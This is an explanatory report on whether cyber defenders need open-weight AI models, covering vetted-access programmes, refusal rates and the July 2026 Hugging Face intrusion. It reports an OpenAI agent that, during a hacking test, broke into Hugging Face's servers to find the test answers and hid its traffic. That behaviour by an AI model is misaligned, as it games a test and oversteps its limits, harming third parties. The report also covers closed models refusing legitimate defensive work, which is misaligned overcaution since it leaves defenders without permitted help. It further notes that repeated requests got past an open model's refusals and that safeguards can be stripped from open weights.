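# Do defenders need open-weight AI models when closed frontier models are available to them?

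## The question, the two sides and how to measure the difference

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and users reach it only through the developer's interface. The frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given time, have mostly been closed. People who defend computer systems use both kinds, but whether they need open models is disputed, because attackers can download those models too.

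Critics of open release say that serious defenders can already use the strongest closed models, so releasing weights mainly helps people who could not get access legitimately. Proponents reply that closed suppliers refuse many defenders, price out others and can cut off any of them, and that some organisations are not allowed to send their data to a supplier. These are factual claims, and most of the evidence so far comes from cybersecurity in 2026. A defender here is anyone who works to prevent, detect or repair harm from attacks, whether a large security firm or a volunteer who maintains free software.

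### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition under which a model can count as open even if its developer keeps the training data and code private. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that the Beijing company Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running its open-weight model Kimi K3. A small hospital does not own that many, but it can rent them, pay a hosting company to run the model, or use a smaller model.

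The developer of a closed model can limit misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring how customers use it, banning accounts, fixing safeguards that people find ways around and, as a last resort, withdrawing the model. Nearly all of these measures depend on controlling access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses these options. The published model keeps its trained refusals, but people who hold the weights can often remove them with further training, and sometimes can get past them without it. When the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

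Safeguards on closed models also fail when users trick the models into giving forbidden answers, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a release is safe because it is closed. But the developer of a closed model can respond to such a failure, while the publisher of an open model has no control over copies that others have already downloaded.

### What defenders do with models

Much defensive work begins with finding vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker could abuse. One old method is fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of unusual input to see what breaks. Kapoor and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which language models helped a popular fuzzing tool reach more of the code. Defenders then have to fix the flaws they find. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the most credible near-term role for open models is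 in parts of this work: making a first pass over candidate flaws, drafting patches, writing tests that catch a flaw if it returns, and analyzing private code that its owner cannot send to an outside service.

Defenders also have to watch running systems. They can use models to sort alerts for signs of an attack in progress and, after an intrusion, to work out from the logs what the attacker did. In July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions, after closed models had refused to do so.

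Providers cannot remove the cause of those refusals, which is that a request to find a flaw in a program reads the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or from a thief. An exploit, a working method of abusing a flaw, is useful to the thief and also to the engineer who must check that the patch stops it. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that a provider who wants to block malicious flaw-hunting will find it hard to tell apart from legitimate work. Loosening a filter so that it turns away fewer defenders also lets more attackers through.

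### The letter of 24 July and the reply of 27 July

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, published by Nvidia as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent American limits on open weights and credits Microsoft with shepherding it. The web version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI.

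Most of the letter is about economic benefits such as cheaper AI, more competition and customers owning what they build, and only a few sentences cover defence against attack. The signatories write that attackers use advanced AI, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to threats. They argue that open models would spread that capability across many teams, whereas relying on a few closed providers would make each one a single point of failure. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

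A defender with a subscription to a closed frontier model already has comparable capabilities, probably better ones, so this argument holds only if many defenders lack a subscription or cannot use it for their work. The signatories offer no evidence of that. Nvidia partly addressed this gap three days later, when it launched an industry group for open security tools. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, it pointed to the Hugging Face refusals and said that defenders need both open and closed frontier models, with the open ones supplying data protection, customization and local control. Under this more careful claim, open models supplement closed ones, so the question is how much they add.

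Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign, published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. Amodei opposes a ban. He considers open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese ones would not stop criminals, because the ban would rarely apply to them. He asks instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also accepts much of the signatories' economic case, including that open-weight models give customers more control.

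The disagreement is over security. Amodei rejects the idea that broad access to capabilities "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers" and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where he expects attack to be much faster than defence. He gives no comparable argument for cybersecurity, and he wants tests before release to settle such questions.

The two documents partly address different questions. The signatories assert that defenders need open release, but never quite assert that it helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts that defenders would benefit more, though he never quite denies that they need it. Both could be right, because a release could be valuable to thousands of defenders and still help attackers more.

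General arguments about whether AI favours attackers or defenders do little to answer the question, because they do not depend much on whether the model is open or closed. An attacker needs to find only one way in that defenders have missed, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. But defenders have better access than any intruder to data from their own systems, and Kapoor and colleagues expected machine-speed analysis of that data to favour defenders.

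### Who profits

The companies in this dispute have a financial stake in it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every extra model people use, because it sells the chips that run them. Replit, a coding company that builds on other firms' models, also signed, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models would put welcome pressure on prices. OpenAI's motive is less obvious because it mostly sells closed models, but Forlini suspects that it fears government control over which models a company may offer.

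Anthropic has the opposite interest. It sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones compete with them. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The White House had also accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models to make Kimi K3. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* calls the company's position "extremely convenient" but also coherent, because selling access to a model the company still controls differs from publishing it.

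None of this makes either side wrong. The signatories include security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, defenders that a closed provider would have little reason to turn away. They may want something that a closed subscription cannot give them, or they may just want cheaper components for their products.

### The critics' argument in premises

The claim that open release does little for defenders and much for attackers needs three premises:

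1. Defenders have access to the best closed models.
2. Closed models are better than open ones at defensive work.
3. Attackers lack that access, or have it only while a provider watches.

If all of them hold, the conclusion is hard to resist, because defenders gain nothing from a second tool that is worse than the first, while attackers get a tool where they had none. A line of policy rests on this reasoning. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes "differential access", which means giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers get, though it warns that the scheme will not be useful in every case and that favouring some defenders could distort competition. AISI likewise treats the months by which open models trail closed ones as preparation time, but specifically for defenders "with access to the most capable closed systems".

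Of the three premises, the superiority of closed models has the strongest support, at least on average. AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. The premise about attackers has weaker support. Saxe makes the best case for it in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Even an attacker who talked a closed model into helping left a record of methods, goals and targets with the provider, and Saxe thinks this risk helped to hold attackers back until GLM-5.2, a capable Chinese open-weight model, removed it in June 2026. But Commey notes that even if a developer doesn't release a model openly, a state agency or a well-funded gang can steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through intermediaries, or use a comparable foreign model. Saxe's argument applies better to cautious criminals than to intelligence services.

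Proponents of open weights mostly dispute the premise that defenders have access to closed frontier models. Cost, for example, limits a maintainer who looks after fifty programs but can afford to check only one a month with a frontier model. Open weights do not automatically solve this problem. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* points out that they replace the supplier's fees with the cost of computing, engineers and checking, and a cheaper model that raises more false alarms can end up costing more.

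Privacy requirements can also prevent a defender from using a closed model. A bank that may not let its source code leave the premises can't use a closed model on that code, whatever contract it has signed, unless the supplier can run the model on the bank's premises. Self-hosting, which means running the model on hardware the user owns or controls, avoids the problem. Sovereignty, the wish not to depend on a foreign or a single supplier, concerns access over time, because a defender who has a frontier model today may lose it next month if somebody else decides to withdraw it.

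Customization is different because it casts doubt on the premise that closed models are better. Published comparisons usually test models without retraining them, but a defender who retrains a weaker open model on years of its own logs may get a better tool for reading those logs. Some closed suppliers also let customers retrain models, within limits, so the advantage of customizing an open model varies by task.

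None of the needs on the proponents' list addresses the premise about attackers. Even if proponents proved every one of them, a critic could still argue that the harm from attackers outweighs the benefit to defenders. Settling the question requires measuring both.

### Counting only the difference

The practice of counting only what a release adds comes from an earlier stage of the debate. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gave an early full statement of the critics' case. It argued that users can strip safeguards from open models, that nobody can undo a release, that stronger models will probably help attackers more than defenders, and that developers can pursue many of the aims of openness by less risky means. Kapoor and colleagues replied in February 2024 that what matters is *marginal* risk, the risk beyond what closed models and existing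 technology already create. They judged six of seven earlier misuse studies incomplete by that standard, and rated the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They also said that their framework could not weigh risks against benefits. In July 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA applied the same test to benefits in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, and added that a new release should count only for what it brings beyond weights already in circulation. Its advice, summarised in a fact sheet (NTIA, 2024), was to monitor the risks and not to restrict the open models of the day. Because those models were far weaker than the ones of 2026, the conclusions about them hold up less well than the method.

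For defenders, the method gives a simple sum. Let $o_i$ be what the new open model is worth to defender $i$, and $c_i$ what the closed access that this defender *really has* is worth. The marginal defensive benefit of the release is

$$B = \sum_i \max(0,\; o_i - c_i).$$

"Worth" could mean the harm prevented in a year, minus the cost of running the model. The maximum is there because nobody has to use the open model, so the gain for a defender with something better is zero, not negative. The word "really" matters because a frontier model that refuses half of a firm's requests is worth to that firm only what it does with the other half.

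Here is an example. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Group | Defenders | Closed access they have | New open model | Gain per defender | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 100 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Firms that closed models often refuse | 1,000 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Organisations with no security staff | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The benefit is 3,000, and all of it goes to the firms that closed models often refuse. A critic who looks only at the large firms compares a 7 with a 10 and concludes that the release is useless to defenders. A proponent who adds up everything the open model is worth to everybody gets 17,700, nearly six times the actual benefit. The 10,000 organisations without security staff get nothing because they have nobody to use the model. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that defensive AI helps only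 those who have access, the right people and enough time to respond.

The benefit of 3,000 depends on what else defenders can use. If closed providers get better at recognising legitimate firms, so that closed access is worth 6 to the firms they used to refuse, the benefit drops to 1,000, and at 7 it drops to zero. If an equally good open model is already out, the new release adds nothing, because $c_i$ has to stand for the best thing the defender already has, open or closed. So open models as a class can be worth a great deal to defenders while almost any single release is worth little, since each new model adds only its improvement on the last.

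The sum can also grow. If a security vendor built the open model into a product that needed no staff, and this raised the model's value to each unstaffed organisation from 1 to 1.5, that group would gain 5,000, more than the refused firms. If the vendor could do the same with a closed model, though, this gain would not count in favour of open weights. The formula also leaves out the protection defenders give one another. For example, a maintainer who repairs a widely used library protects everyone who installs the update. Commey's model has a separate term for such spillovers, and the case for release gets stronger as that term grows.

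Attackers' gain needs the same sum, with the same care about what each of them already has. A state agency with its own models may gain nothing. An amateur with neither skill nor a compliant model may gain nearly the whole value. Commey adds time to the calculation. If an actor finds substitutes at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance that it still has none after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so a release of usefulness $q$ gives that actor an expected extra capability, at that date, of

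$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

In one of Commey's illustrations, a sophisticated attacker would need five years on average to find a substitute ($\lambda = 0.2$) and a defender would need eight months ($\lambda = 1.5$). With equal usefulness and a horizon of one year, release adds 0.82 to the attacker and 0.22 to the defender, so the attacker gains about 3.7 times as much. If the rates were swapped, the defender would gain more. Casual attackers have few other options, so their $\lambda$ is near 0 and release gives them almost all of $q$ in both cases.

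Subtracting attackers' gain in capability from defenders' gain does not give the net effect of a release, because the same capability may do more harm in an attacker's hands than it prevents in a defender's. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, under 2,048 combinations of assumed inputs. Each policy was best under some combinations, and how often it was best depended heavily on the ranges Commey had chosen. The comparison therefore can't settle whether to publish a model's weights. Deciding that would require knowing six quantities that Commey lists as still unmeasured, including how long different defenders take to obtain a usable substitute, how often providers block legitimate defensive work and how long it takes to get an exception, and how much harm would come from attackers who could not act without a public release.

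The pre-release tests that Amodei wants would help measure $q$, the usefulness of the model, but would reveal little about who already has a substitute. Providers could use their existing records to count the times they refused defenders. The harm from newly enabled attackers is harder to measure because, as NTIA warned in 2024, the evidence may appear only after the weights are released.

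## Vetted access to closed models: Project Glasswing and OpenAI's programmes

Vetted access, which developers often call "trusted access", lets screened users work with a closed model under fewer restrictions. It is the critics' strongest evidence. In April 2026, about fifty organisations, many of which make widely relied-upon software, received a model that was better at attacking software than any the public could buy or download. They could use it to repair their own products before attackers had an equally capable model.

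### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. The company judged that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and said it did not plan to make this model generally available. The outside launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

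The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement.

CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks were all on the list, and all four later backed the July letter in favour of open weights. They already had early access to the strongest model, so they must have wanted open models for some other reason.

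Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

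Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws anyone had confirmed or fixed. It argued that details would put users at risk until patches were widely installed. The counts it did publish for confirmation and repair come from a separate effort, in which Anthropic itself ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
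| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Real, and still high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for the raw findings. About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, which is a good record for an automated tool, but maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious ones reported to them. Across all severities, 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed in 281 projects had been patched (6%), according to totals that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

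Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in these data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. The number of patches is small partly because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of these reports were only weeks old. Anthropic also thinks it missed some fixes that maintainers made without an announcement. But it concedes that the number is also low because open-source maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

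Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. This matters for the critics' case because, if cheaper models find flaws about as well, defenders outside Glasswing missed less than the publicity suggested. Anthropic wrote that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. The research group Epoch AI compared results on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in exploit development, the step after finding a flaw. So much of the partners' advantage was probably the ability to prove that a flaw was dangerous, which helps a team decide what to fix first.

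On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most of them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new members. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200.

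### One model sold in two versions

A week later Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for the general public. Automatic filters screen users' requests, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers those in sensitive categories such as cybersecurity or biology. Claude Mythos 5, which doesn't have those restrictions, remained available only to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both briefly unavailable that month after an order from the White House.

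Anthropic said that requests went to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, including people who use the model to write letters or plan holidays. A security analyst who works on exploits and malware all day would trigger the filter far more often.

The split has continued. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the November 2026 versions, as the same underlying model, so vetted users gain the removal of safeguards, not extra intelligence. Mythos has also become much cheaper. The preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40.

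According to SecurityWeek, Claude Opus 5, another public model, can search source code for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic still blocks it from scanning finished programs without their source code, from penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and from writing exploits. Maintainers can therefore check their own code without applying for vetted access, but defenders need permission to use the model to take apart a suspicious program or show that an old flaw still works after a patch.

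Since August, business customers have also been able to use Mythos through Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes but cannot give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access is the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer the model, whereas a tool that returns only patches gives that user little they could misuse. Anthropic is also building Mythos into other firms' security products on the same principle. These products reach many more defenders, but only for the tasks they were built to do.

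### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's programme began earlier than Glasswing and admitted more people, at first with less powerful tools. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. In April, a week after Glasswing, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model further trained for defensive work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explained that the new model was less likely to refuse legitimate security requests. OpenAI said it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

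In May, OpenAI offered three levels of access with GPT-5.5. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a user who asks for a working exploit of a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary model declines and offers a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declines to run the exploit against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber does that. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive and was not meant to be significantly more capable. Stealing credentials, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems were still supposed to be off limits for members.

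In June OpenAI let approved security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. In August it reorganised its programmes under the name Daybreak, which now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, gives access to its general models without the filters that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained for security work, which in August meant GPT-5.6-Cyber.

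The difference between the tiers is enormous for some kinds of work. OpenAI put together a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or getting around a login, and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
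| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because it switches off only the filters around the model. The trained refusals remain, and OpenAI had to train a separate model to remove most of them. These cases are deliberately hard, and OpenAI gave no comparable figures for everyday defensive requests, where Blue should help much more. Still, somebody who passed the check in July and got GPT-5.5-Cyber would have been refused on about four in ten of these hard cases. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

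GPT-5.6-Cyber, the permissive model, did worse than ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. It still found two unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and more than 400 in the kernel (the core) of a popular operating system. Daybreak probably has a newer model now, because Anthropic's comparison table for Mythos 5.2 includes a "GPT-6 Cyber".

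OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, argues that defenders have a brief window before strong attack capabilities become widely available. It calls on governments to require AI developers, the companies that host models, and their customers to secure the systems they control, and to spend more on old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. Its proposal for getting advanced AI to defenders follows OpenAI's commercial strategy, since it calls for more of what Daybreak already does.

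### How a defender gets in

Anthropic's route for everyone outside Glasswing is its Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded on 6 October. A defender needs a paid plan first, then applies through an online portal either as a business or as an individual. Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work and accept the terms, and organisations also have to confirm that they protect their accounts, for example with multi-factor login. What happens next depends on the tier, as set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

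| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, at present longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

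All three tiers include Mythos, but the higher tiers demand much more proof. A company's in-house testing team must provide evidence of an established security programme and of its own qualifications or past work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and produce a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews each application for the top tier with the American government. It moved existing Glasswing members into that tier.

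OpenAI's process is broadly similar. In April, individuals could verify their identity online, while companies applied through an account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). Under Daybreak, OpenAI also asks for legal assurances about how members will use the models and monitors that use. Since September, it has required individuals to log in with a hardware security key. OpenAI opens both tiers to approved individuals, whereas Anthropic admits them only to its lowest tier, so an independent researcher who writes exploits can apply for the most permissive tools from OpenAI but not from Anthropic.

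Approved members still face several limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier, which will not hinder honest defenders, but it also warns that members may still run into refusals for work their tier allows. A security firm needs separate approval before it uses the model for clients, and nobody may yet sell a product in which customers give the model their own instructions. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations of its policies.

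Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default to check for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption can use the programme without retention, but only for internal work. For others, Anthropic is preparing a system that would run its automatic monitoring on records held in the customer's own cloud storage, though this was not yet generally available at the start of December. The system might satisfy a customer that only objects to a supplier keeping its source code, but not one whose code must stay on its premises, because the model would still run elsewhere.

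These checks can also let attackers in. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026), Ondrejka complains that authorisation and audit bind defenders while attackers use stolen accounts or whatever else works. He is the technology chief of a company that sells planning software to the military and, he says, has a commercial interest in the access rules. He also admits that intruders would steal credentials to get verified access. The hardware keys and expiring passwords are meant to prevent this, but each one makes joining a little harder for a volunteer.

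### Who is inside and who is not

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces as of 3 September. A workspace is a shared account, so the number of separate organisations may be lower. Anthropic had about 200 organisations in Glasswing in June, and its guide to the wider verification programme gives no total.

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if that means only 200,000, and no organisation belongs to both programmes, the published counts cover about 1% of them. The true share must be higher by now, because Anthropic's programme has been open to a much wider group since October, but it would have to be about fifty times as high for most of these defenders to have access through the programmes.

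The participants are also unrepresentative of defenders as a whole. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy institute's analysis, described Glasswing at its launch as limited to a few major technology companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that security firms now compete on access to models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure, which gives Anthropic and OpenAI influence over which firms succeed. A young firm with one certified tester can only respond by waiting and hiring more staff.

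Volunteer maintainers are better off than they were in April. They can apply to Anthropic as individuals with an ordinary subscription, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. On the cheapest paid plan, they pay for Mythos by usage. Anthropic is also giving $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source projects. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. Maintainers share that $1 billion with water utilities, local governments, community banks and others, starting in the United States.

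Defenders outside the United States have received access later and mostly by invitation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, joined Glasswing in June. In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in the previous year. A ministry in a country that neither company has approached can apply, but approval for Anthropic's top tier depends partly on the US government.

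Organisations that don't know they are about to be attacked are the hardest to enrol. A clinic with no security team has no reason to apply in advance, and on the night it discovers an intruder, two days is too long to wait. Even a technically strong company can find itself in this position, as Hugging Face did in July.

By the autumn, $c_i$ (the value, in the earlier sum, of the closed access a defender really has) was high for a few thousand organisations. For the rest, it was limited to what the public models would do for them. Outsiders still benefit from members' repairs, as the clinic does when Microsoft uses Mythos to fix a program the clinic has installed. Choosing members whose software reaches 100 million people was a sensible way to protect outsiders without admitting them. But it doesn't fix flaws in an outsider's own code or badly configured systems, and it doesn't help the clinic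 read its logs that night.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The evidence suggests that access to a strong model is not what defenders lack for finding vulnerabilities, at least in open-source software. The discussion so far has rested on the assumption that it is.

Anthropic says that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find new flaws and now depends on how quickly they can check, report and patch them. By May it had yet to pass on 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws already patched, so it understates the wait. OpenAI likewise described defenders as overwhelmed by the number of vulnerabilities found. Both companies have some interest in talking about the backlog because they sell tools for dealing with it,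 unlike the maintainers who asked for fewer reports.

A little arithmetic shows what a backlog does to the value of a better model. Suppose tools find $D$ real flaws a month in a project and its maintainers can repair $R$. The number repaired each month is

$$\min(D, R).$$

If $D$ is 100 and $R$ is 20, a model that doubles $D$ leaves repairs at 20 a month, and the backlog grows by 180 a month instead of 80. The better model helps only if it picks out the most dangerous flaws or raises $R$ by writing good patches. But if a company has $D = 5$ and $R = 20$, doubling $D$ leads to five more repairs a month.

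In the three weeks after Claude Security opened to business customers, they used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's open-source scan, which used the stronger Mythos model, led to 97 patches over a longer period. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for volunteers. The vulnerabilities in the two groups may differ in severity, but it seems clear that having someone available to make the repairs mattered more than having Mythos.

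A programme can also raise $R$ for volunteers. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run a project called Patch the Planet, in which experts check what the models find, then write and test a fix before a maintainer has to look at it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reported 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects by the start of November, 661 patches, and 458 patches that maintainers had accepted. Accepted patches came to about 24% of the issues, compared with 6% for Anthropic's scan in May. OpenAI's project had had more time, so the comparison is skewed in its favour, but maintainers were short of finished work and accepted more than two thirds of the patches available to them.

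For the critics, this means that a head start helps only to the extent that defenders fix flaws while it lasts. If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured holds, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between early August and early November, counting from 7 April. An attacker with the open model could then find any flaw still waiting to be fixed, and could act on it without waiting for a maintainer.

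This does little to strengthen the case for open weights. Giving another ten thousand people a free tool for finding bugs in the same open-source libraries would mostly add to the backlog of bugs waiting to be fixed. An open model is more useful when the person running it can also fix the bugs, as with a company's private code, but public closed models that require no vetting are also available for that work.

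The shortage of repair capacity matters less for other defensive work, such as sorting alerts or working out what an intruder took, because defenders can do it without waiting for a volunteer to approve a patch. If a model refuses a request during an attack, the defender loses time immediately.

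## The Hugging Face intrusion: when closed models refused a defender

Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, ran into such refusals in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into its systems. The closed frontier models its security team first tried would not analyze much of the evidence, so the team switched to an open-weight model on its own servers and finished the analysis. Supporters of open weights have cited the case ever since. It is good evidence for part of their argument, but Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to respond.

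The attackers were OpenAI models that, during an internal hacking test, searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers.

### What the investigators had to find out

The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, describes the investigation. The team had to establish the order of events, find out which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, separate real damage from decoys, and collect traces that would help it recognise the same attacker again. Hugging Face ran AI agents over the entire log of more than 17,000 actions and says they did in hours what would usually take days.

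Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The attacker had encrypted much of its traffic and split it into pieces. noze, an Italian IT company, reports in its summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team found after working out the encryption. A company that stopped there could have left most of the stolen keys working.

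The investigation also gave Hugging Face specific findings to report to its customers. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces a summary in which the company says the attacker opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking test, and read some records of search queries. The attacker had also gained the ability to change Hugging Face's source code, but the review found no unauthorised changes.

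Hugging Face did not at first name the closed models that had refused its requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the second account identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, to decode the attacker's traffic and build a tool for browsing the record.

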